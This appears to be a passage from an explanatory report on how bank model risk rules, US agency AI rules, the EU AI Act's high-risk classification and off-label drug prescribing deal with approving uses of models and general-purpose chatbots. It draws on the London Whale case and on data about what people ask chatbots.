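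A weakness of the definition is that it counts only financial consequences. Wrongly refusing 500 creditworthy applicants might cost a bank very little, so the bank could reasonably rate the model as low risk even though the refusals matter a great deal to the applicants. Laws against discrimination in lending still apply, but they are a separate check.

### The London Whale

The best-documented failure of a bank's own model approval happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank's management task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each reconstructed it in a 2013 report, the latter titled *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

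The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed one of the office's London traders "the London Whale" because of the size of the trades. The bank set a $95 million limit on the office's "value at risk", an estimate of the most it should lose on 19 trading days out of 20.

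In January 2012 the office exceeded its risk limit and helped push the whole bank over a separate one. Staff in the office thought the existing value-at-risk model overstated the risk, and they were preparing a replacement. The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of the month. The office's measured risk promptly fell from $132 million to $66 million, which took it from $37 million over its limit to $29 million under it without selling anything.

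Part of the fall probably came from an arithmetic mistake. One spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead, which made market movements look half as large as they were. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, for example, dividing the change by the average, 102, gives 3.9%, while dividing by the sum, 204, gives 2.0%. The task force concluded that the error had probably lowered the risk figure, but could not determine by exactly how much.

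The office's traders kept buying. According to the Senate subcommittee, the net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and revised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from the $67 million it had published in April to $129 million.

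The model was clearly faulty, at least as the office had built it in spreadsheets. The office also used it badly, switching to it just when a lower number would get the office out of trouble and pressing for a quick decision. But the bank could have caught both problems in the review. The reviewers knew that staff copied data between spreadsheets by hand and considered the process error-prone. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation, and nobody checked whether it had. They also accepted limited testing against past results.

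The bank had a review group, separate from the traders, that examined the model before its first use and attached a plan for fixing its weaknesses. The previous US guidance, SR 11-7, had called for effective challenge since April 2011. But the reviewers lacked the time, and probably the standing, to refuse approval.

A correct value-at-risk figure might not have prevented the losses. The Senate subcommittee found that the office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers often responded by raising the limit or ignoring the breach. Value at risk also describes losses on an ordinary bad day and captures little of the cost of getting out of a position so large that selling it moves the market. The model would have been a poor guide to that danger even with its formula corrected. The Federal Reserve notes that even a sound model can carry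 high risk if people misuse it.

### What changed in 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 after fifteen years and is looser in several ways. SR 11-7 had no size threshold, but the regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they rely on many complex models or do more than traditional community banking.

The regulators also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. SR 11-7 was not law either, but it listed many things that banks "should" do, and examiners judged banks against it. Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to an "unsafe or unsound" practice, but this is a higher bar. In August 2026 regulators also issued a final rule defining such practices. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that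 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

The definition of a model is narrower too, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The most important change for AI is in a footnote, where the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine learning remains covered, so the guidance applies to a neural network that scores card applicants but not to a chatbot that reads the same applications and recommends whom to accept. Banks are supposed to work out suitable controls for the chatbot themselves.

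Bankers disagree about the exclusion of generative AI from the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that banks have to resolve many of their concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own. A more sympathetic opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the technology is moving too fast for any fixed framework. On that reading, the old guidance was about the risk of using bad models, and the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. The speed of change is a fair reason not to write detailed rules, but a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from general principles such as "write down the purpose" and "have someone independent check it", which don't depend much on the technology.

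The exclusion was meant to be temporary. The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the three regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". By early December, more than seven months later, neither the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) nor its *2026 News Releases* (2026) listed such a request.

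### The November framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down, before deploying a system, what the system is and isn't for, who can use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person has to step in. The bank may then assess each use case, and reassess it after a material change. Relevant factors include how serious a wrong decision would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

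The unit here is the use case, and the model's sophistication matters little. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents (OCC, 2026). SR 26-2 would probably not treat the simple agent as a model. The newer framework is the better guide for such products because it starts from what the software can do to the bank and its customers.

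The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves each output or action before it takes effect, whereas a person "on the loop" watches the system and can intervene. A clerk who approves every large transfer is in the loop. If an agent handles thousands of small payments an hour, the bank can realistically only have someone on the loop, who will sometimes notice an error only after the money has gone.

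The "may" in these descriptions is deliberate. Morrison Foerster explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, but it does indicate what examiners will look at. An examiner can ask about an agent that a bank has deployed without a written purpose, but cannot fault the bank simply for departing from the framework.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. By October, three US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they used Chinese technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*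 (2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group. These measures supervise the bank and do not require it to get a regulator's permission before it starts using a system.

In Britain and Canada, by contrast, generative AI can fall within scope. The UK's SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2023, has no section on generative AI, but its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model's written recommendation. SS1/23 applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Canada's E-23, which the country's financial supervisor published in 2025 and which takes effect in May 2027, includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and has no exception for generative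 AI. It covers insurers as well as banks. A bank that used the same chatbot for lending decisions in all three countries could have to treat it as a model in London and Toronto but not in New York.

### High-impact uses in federal agencies

US government agencies also approve their own uses of AI, but under binding instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The instructions are in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21.

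The stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Examples include decisions about access to housing, credit, employment or government services, and decisions that affect health or critical infrastructure. OMB also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients. An agency can set aside the presumption for a particular use if it documents why that use doesn't meet the definition.

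Before a high-impact use starts, the agency has to test the system under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the findings of an independent reviewer within the agency. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk. This is a full approval, and unlike a bank's, the rules require a named person to give it. Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train the staff who operate it, make sure people can intervene, and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to make their existing uses comply, and they are supposed to stop any high-impact use that doesn't.

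Agencies can run small, time-limited pilots without meeting all of these requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks the pilot. The officer can also waive one or more requirements for a specific use, after finding in writing that meeting them would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer reports each waiver to OMB within 30 days and reviews it every year, and the agency publishes a summary. The second ground deserves more scrutiny because the organisation that wants to use the system judges what counts as an "unacceptable impediment", and JPMorgan's office also considered its need urgent.

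### One entry for an assistant, or one for each use

Federal agencies have to publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases, so outsiders can see how a use-based scheme works for general assistants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared selected agencies' inventories for 2023 and 2024. Total use cases rose from 571 to 1,110, and those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6% of the total to about 25%.

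Agencies have tended to list an AI assistant as a single entry in their inventories of AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory, for example, had one entry for commercial chatbots that generate text and another for DHSChat, the department's own internal assistant. Each entry covers whatever thousands of employees use the tools for. OMB's reporting form for that year also let agencies mark an entry as a common commercial use, such as summarising a long report or searching for information. These categories describe a kind of activity more than a task in a particular setting.

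This makes the counts hard to interpret. A narrow image classifier that a few analysts use and a chatbot open to a whole department each count as one, so the inventories are a better guide to how many tools agencies have than to how many decisions AI influences.

It also weakens the high-impact test. An agency can honestly classify its chatbot as low-impact because most employees use it to tidy up emails. Then a caseworker pastes in a benefits claim, asks whether the claimant qualifies, and copies the answer into the file. The output may well have become a principal basis for the decision on that claim. But because the inventory still lists the chatbot only as low-impact, nobody has tested it for judging benefits claims or told the claimant how to appeal against its answer.

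If a department with 10,000 users listed every use separately, it would collect thousands of entries, most of them trivial, and reviewers would have no time for the few that matter. It is more practical to approve the assistant once for ordinary office work, state which decisions it may not inform, and require a separate entry and assessment before anyone uses it for one of those. This is consistent with the OCC's idea of writing down what a system is not for. It depends on employees recognising when a use needs a separate assessment, or on the organisation checking its logs. The caseworker in the example probably saw the question as a way to save ten minutes, not as a use that needed assessing.

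## The EU AI Act's high-risk uses

American agencies use OMB's definition to judge whether a use of AI is high-impact, whereas EU legislators listed specific "high-risk" uses in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. A company that sells a system for one of these uses will have to meet the same requirements in every member state. None of the requirements applies yet, because legislators postponed them in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act.

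High risk is one of the EU AI Act's four tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview from the EU's executive, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, the generation of nude images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal if their makers meet the requirements. Makers of some other systems have only a duty of transparency, such as letting people know that they are talking to a chatbot. Makers of most software, such as spam filters, have no duties under this scheme. General-purpose models have separate rules, which apply regardless of the model's use.

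### Two routes into high risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the use it is for. Article 6(1) covers the first case, using the list in Annex I of EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the safety law requires an outside body to check the product. The insulin coach would almost certainly count, because European law generally requires an outside check for software that guides treatment.

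Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only particular uses under each heading are high-risk. Under "employment", for example, they include selecting job applicants and evaluating workers' performance, but not answering a new employee's questions about company policy.

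The applicant ranker is clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a very similar tool that scores CVs against a job description and gives recruiters the top five candidates. The Commission would treat that tool as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because a human reviewer doesn't change the tool's purpose.

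Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that plays only a minor part in a decision. It lists four grounds for exemption, which the Commission wants read narrowly.

| Ground | Hiring software that could qualify | Hiring software that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Booking interviews, or checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Deciding which qualifications a job needs and scoring CVs against them |
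| Improving finished human work | Tidying the wording of a recruiter's interview report | Replacing the recruiter's recommendation with a different one |
| Finding patterns in past decisions | Auditing last year's anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Evaluating the recruiters who made those decisions |
| Preparing for a decision | Putting CVs into a searchable database | Labelling each CV "high fit" or "low fit" |

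A provider cannot use any of these grounds for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour. Ranking applicants nearly always involves profiling, so the ranker's maker can't get an exemption. Splitting the ranker into separate programs that extract skills, score them and sort the scores wouldn't change this, because the Commission would assess them together as a single system. It would do the same with several AI agents working together.

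A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the reasons, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements.

### What a provider must do before sale

Suppose the ranker's maker accepts that its product is high-risk. It must then meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 17 of the Act, whose current wording is in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The maker has to work out what could go wrong, both when recruiters use the ranker as intended and when they misuse it in predictable ways. It must also check that its training and test data are relevant and representative, and look for bias. Testing whether the ranker marks down applicants from an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants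 belong to it, and the Act lets companies process such sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions.

The maker must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and design the system so that a recruiter can understand its output and overrule it. It must give customers instructions that cover the ranker's purpose, accuracy and known limits. It needs a quality management system, with written procedures for designing and testing the product and for handling changes. After the sale, it must monitor how the ranker performs and report serious incidents.

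This resembles what a careful bank does with a credit model. But the Act rarely gives a number to meet. For example, it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for the ranker or a maximum gap between the rates at which it selects men and women. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the detail, and authorities will presume that a provider following an official standard complies with the matching requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

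### Who decides

For most listed uses, the provider decides whether its own system meets the requirements. The ranker's maker reviews its documentation and procedures, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in the EU database. It can then start selling without any official looking at the documentation first, whereas UpDoc's maker had to wait 85 days for FDA's decision. The people who built the ranker can also do the review, which would not count as effective challenge in a bank.

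This is still an approval, but the company is approving its own product. When officials or salespeople call a high-risk system "compliant", they usually mean that its maker has concluded that it complies.

Among the listed uses, only biometrics, such as recognising faces in a crowd, can require an outside assessor, and even there a provider that fully applies official standards can often assess itself. For products under Annex I, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which may involve a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. In 2026 legislators clarified that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's safety law lets manufacturers that follow official standards assess themselves, they can still do so if they also follow standards covering the AI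 requirements.

Government authorities mostly act after a system is on sale. They can demand documents, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whether these powers deter a provider from approving a poor system depends on how often authorities check.

### What a general-purpose system is for

Whether a system falls under the listed uses depends on its intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its documents and sales material. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or predictable interaction with other systems.

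If a company sells software for tidying meeting notes and a manager uses it to grade staff, the software doesn't become high-risk as sold, even if the company could have predicted the misuse. But if a system is high-risk for some other reason, its provider has to plan for foreseeable misuse.

A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious intended purpose. Under paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission would deem a system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses if the seller presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies particularly to uses that the system can perform and the seller could reasonably foresee. Such a seller couldn't avoid mentioning recruitment and then rely on the argument that it never intended that use.

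A disclaimer alone does not keep a system out of the high-risk category. If the terms of service exclude high-risk uses but the seller's examples or advertising promote them, the system is still high-risk. The seller has to describe any limits on use clearly and concretely, and keep them consistent across all its materials.

American medical device law works almost the opposite way. A chatbot usually stays outside FDA review if its maker makes no medical claims, whereas under paragraph 12 a seller who said nothing would be responsible for more.

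Paragraph 12 doesn't fit the definitions perfectly. Foreseeable misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition, yet the Commission treats foreseeability as a reason to bring a use inside it. The simplest way to reconcile them is to count a foreseeable use as part of the intended purpose unless the seller has clearly ruled it out, in which case it is misuse. That is a sensible rule, but a seller could reply that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specified, and that a provider can't have specified a use it never mentioned. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

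A customer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The last condition expressly covers general-purpose systems. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, counts simply using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, as well as building an agent to sift CVs. On this reading, a company could become a provider by typing a request. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should clarify the minimum that makes a customer a provider.

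When a customer becomes the provider, the original seller stops being the provider of that system. The 2026 amendments specify the help the seller must give the new provider once the high-risk rules apply, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The seller will not have to give this help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

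### One employer and three versions of the terms

A hotel chain in Spain has 400 applicants for 20 jobs. Its recruiters paste the CVs into a general chatbot the chain subscribes to and ask for a ranking. If the high-risk rules already applied, who had to meet them would depend on what the chatbot's seller had told its customers.

| | No limits | A bare disclaimer | Consistent limits |
|---|---|---|---|
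| What the seller tells customers | The chatbot is "an assistant for every task in your business" | The terms exclude high-risk uses, but an advertisement shows a manager shortlisting CVs | The terms, instructions and advertising all rule out evaluating job applicants and the other listed uses |
| Is the chatbot high-risk as sold? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who is the provider of the ranking system? | The seller | The seller | The hotel chain |
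| What must the hotel chain do? | Use the system properly | Use the system properly | Meet all the requirements for a provider |

If the seller sets no limits on the chatbot's use, it should have assessed it before sale for every listed use, including hiring, marking exams and scoring borrowers, which would be an enormous job. The hotel chain is only the deployer, so it has to follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee the ranking, and tell the applicants about it.

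A bare disclaimer leads to the same result under paragraph 12. The hotel chain has broken its contract, but it hasn't made the chatbot high-risk, because the chatbot already was when the seller sold it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, assigns responsibility differently. It argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines the tool's intended purpose by choosing its specific use. On that view, the chain could become the provider even if the seller had set no limits.

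If the seller has clearly and consistently ruled out uses such as ranking CVs, the chain has changed the chatbot's purpose and become its provider. Before ranking any CVs, the chain would have to document a system whose training data it has never seen, test it for bias and sign a declaration that it complies. The seller wouldn't have to help. In practice, the chain would have to stop or buy a product built and assessed for hiring. In the hypothetical case from CEE Legal Matters, an employee who uses Copilot against the rules puts the employer in the same position.

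Sellers will probably prefer consistent limits, which spare them both the assessment and the duty to help. The draft guidelines could then shift most of the responsibility to customers, many of whom won't know they have it. Paragraph 12 also covers how the seller presents the product, and doesn't require the chatbot to refuse to rank applicants. So a seller could comply by editing its documents without changing the chatbot, and the 400 applicants would get the same ranking under all three versions.

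The choice of terms also affects who enforces the rules. If the seller trained the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise the seller, while Spanish authorities would supervise the hotel chain. A Spanish authority that suspected the seller of breaking the rules could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office would have up to four months to say whether it would do so. If the chain were the provider, Spanish authorities would normally handle the case.

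### The postponed rules and the unfinished guidelines

Under the original Act, the high-risk requirements would have applied to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to the products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law was published on 24 July and was to take effect three days later, less than a week before the original start date.

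Systems already on the market will stay exempt after those dates unless their designs change significantly. If the ranker's maker lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant change of design. If it does, the exemption will not last long for most products, because developers release new models often. Some makers might then keep an old and less accurate model to stay exempt.

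The guidelines are also late. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission had to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the drafts only appeared on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December the Commission was still offering only the drafts. Paragraph 12 could therefore change, and sellers of general-purpose systems have an interest in changing it.

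### Adding a use to the list

The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so an authority can't treat a system as high-risk just because it resembles a listed one. The Commission must review the list every year. Article 7 lets it add a use through a "delegated act", secondary law that it can adopt without the full legislative process. The new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed.

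Suppose rental agents start using AI to rank prospective tenants by how they write their messages. Annex III covers credit scoring but not tenant selection in general. The Commission could reasonably argue that renting a home is an essential private service, which would put the new use inside an existing area of the annex. It would then consult national experts, draft the delegated act and send it to the Parliament and the Council. Either could block the act within three months or extend that period by another three.

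The Commission might not notice the software until its next yearly review, up to a year after the first agents bought it. If it then spent six months on drafting and consultation, the new listing could come into force almost two years after the practice began. The Commission could act faster by starting before the review, but letting agents would still have many months to build the software into their work.

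The Parliament and the Council have to amend the Act itself to add a use outside the eight areas. For example, a companion chatbot for lonely people doesn't fit any of the areas if it works only by text and makes no medical claims. The 2026 amendments changed many parts of the Act but added no uses to Annex III.

### Too broad and too narrow

A list of uses can be criticised for covering harmless systems and missing harmful ones, and both criticisms have some merit here. On the product route, the European Parliament and Council accepted in 2026 that the original definition of a safety component risked making too many systems high-risk. They have now excluded AI that only helps the user or makes a product more efficient or convenient, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that decides where an empty lift waits probably no longer counts as a safety component, but software that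 detects a person in the doorway still does.

The listed uses have a similar problem, though legislators did not change them. One example in the draft guidelines is a website that ranks self-employed people for households that need a job done. The European Commission would treat it as high-risk because the ranking affects the workers' future income. That makes sense if most of a city's plumbers depend on the website, but much less if it is a small directory that brings each plumber two jobs a year. Under Annex III, the same duties apply to both, whereas a bank would treat them differently because it considers how much depends on a model.

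The list also treats some similar cases differently. According to the draft guidelines, software that scores a baker is high-risk when the baker applies for a personal loan, but not when the baker's company applies, because the company is then the main beneficiary. In either case, the baker could lose the business because of an unfair score.

The Commission defends the list as targeted and proportionate. Most systems in the eight areas stay free of the requirements, and a system has the same status in every member state. Article 6(3) lets providers exempt systems that hardly affect a decision. This is a fair but partial answer to the complaint about breadth. The exemptions depend on the system's role in the decision, with no separate test of how much harm it could do, so the small directory of plumbers doesn't qualify.

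The complaint that the list is too narrow is harder to answer, because a closed list gives companies certainty by leaving out whatever its drafters didn't think of. OMB's rules for American agencies avoid this by having a general definition as well as a list. An agency that used AI to choose tenants for public housing would have to assess it without waiting for anyone to amend a list. The drawback is that each agency has to interpret the definition, and may do so in its own favour.

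European legislators took a different approach to fake nude images when they added the new prohibition in 2026. The ban covers systems made to produce such images. It also covers image generators with an innocent purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A general-purpose provider can't avoid the ban by writing better terms of service, because the ban depends on what the system can do and how well the provider prevents misuse.

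## How well uses can be foreseen

All the regimes described so far approve uses, so somebody has to name a use before anyone can check it. Many people think this can't work for general-purpose AI. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Canadian members of parliament that nobody can count everything people will do with a tool like ChatGPT. In his testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he compared regulating such a model one application at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole.

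There is decent evidence on how well uses can be foreseen. Doctors have prescribed drugs for unapproved uses for decades, and researchers have measured how often this happens and how the patients fare. More recently, AI companies and academics have published counts of what people ask chatbots.

### Prescribing off-label

As with devices, American doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions that aren't on its FDA-approved label. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, measured how often doctors did so in 2001, using nationally representative data on 160 common drugs and the diagnoses for which they were prescribed. They checked each pairing of drug and diagnosis against the label and the scientific literature. About 21% of uses, or roughly 150 million, were off-label, and 73% of those, or around 15% of all uses, had little or no scientific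 support.

The average hides large differences between drugs. Off-label uses made up 83% of the total for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that at least 85% of the 24 million American prescriptions for it in 2019 were for other conditions, often insomnia or anxiety.

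*Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) analysed 1.6 million prescriptions that 46,770 Americans reported between 2016 and 2021. In 25% of them, none of the patient's known conditions matched the drug's label, and the share rose to 44% when only the condition linked to the prescription was considered. Patients described their own conditions in interviews, so some of this apparent off-label use may just reflect incomplete records. But a large minority of prescriptions clearly fall outside what the regulator approved.

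Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, examined whether off-label use is more dangerous by following 46,021 adults who started 151,305 prescriptions at primary care clinics in Quebec between 2005 and 2009. Doctors could record the reason for each prescription and its outcome in the clinics' electronic records. The rates below are per 10,000 person-months, so 10,000 patients taking a drug for one month count the same as 1,000 taking it for ten. The comparison adjusts for differences between patients.

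| Use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Risk compared with approved use |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 44% higher |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 54% higher |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not in the abstract | 10% higher, which could be chance |

The extra risk was mostly in off-label uses without strong evidence. For well-supported uses, the data are compatible with anything from a 12% lower risk to a 38% higher one. The study was observational, and doctors may turn to unapproved uses for patients who are sicker or haven't responded to the usual treatment. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that. A much smaller Italian study of 230 children, *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, found adverse reactions with about 13% of prescriptions, whether off-label or approved.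 The risk was higher for children taking two or more off-label drugs, although they may have been more seriously ill.

Medicine accepts this because off-label treatment has benefits. It is the only option for some patients, including many for whom nobody is likely to run a trial, according to *Off-Label Medication*. It is also one way doctors discover new uses. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a patient who had reacted severely to traces of wheat for about two decades. After starting dupilumab for eczema, the patient accidentally ate wheat and had no reaction. The immunologist Oral Alpan and colleagues then reported seven more patients whose food allergies improved on the drug. A committee listing dupilumab's future uses would probably have missed this one. However, one doctor usually sees too few patients to tell a real effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery,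 according to *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*.

To reduce the dangers of off-label use, regulators can put warnings on drug labels and stop manufacturers from advertising unapproved uses. Britain has marked new drugs with a black triangle to tell doctors to take extra care, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2006). This warning doesn't require anyone to predict how doctors will use the drug.

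Warnings seem to have a fairly weak effect on how drugs are prescribed. In American data, Blankart and Lichtenberg found that 54% of prescriptions went to patients with at least one condition listed as a reason not to take the drug. That figure probably includes many minor cautions, since British research they cite found only about four such cases a year per 1,000 patients taking several drugs. But they also cite a study in which new policies and label changes did not reduce unsupported uses of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production.

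Restricted distribution is a stronger control. In 1998 FDA approved thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects around 1960, for a complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. Doctors soon prescribed it mostly for cancer, an off-label use. The same controls applied to those patients, so FDA could guard against birth defects without having to foresee that use.

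These tools mostly rely on the doctor or pharmacist, who stands between the product and the patient, whereas a chatbot answers its user directly.

### What people ask chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and academic economists, was the first large study of ChatGPT use. It covers consumer accounts from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults used the product. Software classified a representative sample of conversations, so no person had to read them. Nearly 80% of the conversations were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

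OpenAI has continued to classify ChatGPT messages since then. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) analyses the files OpenAI released in October 2026, which cover a million messages a month from adults with consumer accounts.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
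| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

These categories are too broad to help a health regulator much. "Practical guidance" includes questions about both fixing a tap and chest pain. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is more detailed. It draws on ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share. Its published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026, which a language model sorted into 28 subjects. Health and medicine was the largest, ahead of work and making images.

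The share of conversations about health depends heavily on what the researchers count.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2026 | ChatGPT messages about healthcare, worldwide | Over 5% |
| Rutgers University | Conversations mainly about health and medicine | 10.2% |
| Rutgers University | All conversations about health, including emotional support | 22% |
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | Claude conversations asking what to do about one's own health | About 1.6% |

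The last row comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude chatbot and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 6% of these asked what the person should do in their own life, and 27% of those were about health and wellness. The 6% excludes requests for facts, so a question about the normal dose of a painkiller wouldn't count. Claude's users also aren't representative of the public.

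In the Rutgers University data, emotional support made up about a fifth of health conversations, or roughly 4% of all conversations. Politics, government and law accounted for 7.8% of all conversations. Just over half of those, also about 4% of the total, were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, though only some of these were legal advice in the usual sense.

Counting people instead of conversations gives much higher figures. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 47.0% of surveyed ChatGPT users had used it for health advice, 26.7% for mental health support and 12.7% for legal guidance. In January 2026 OpenAI said that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare every week. By July more than 300 million were doing so, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout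 tests consumer trust in AI*.

No regulator cleared ChatGPT for any of these uses, and the FDA does not review chatbots whose makers make no medical claims. Anthropic found people asking serious questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration routes and credit card debt. Some told Claude that they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Without a doctor to check the answer, they are worse off than most patients who receive an off-label prescription.

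### What was predictable at launch

The broad ways people would use ChatGPT were predictable when it launched in 2022. People had been typing symptoms into search engines for years. In the 1960s, some users confided in ELIZA, a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a therapist, even though they knew it wasn't human. By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's usage policies forbade using its models to diagnose or treat health conditions, or to give tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed it, so the company had evidently thought of both uses.

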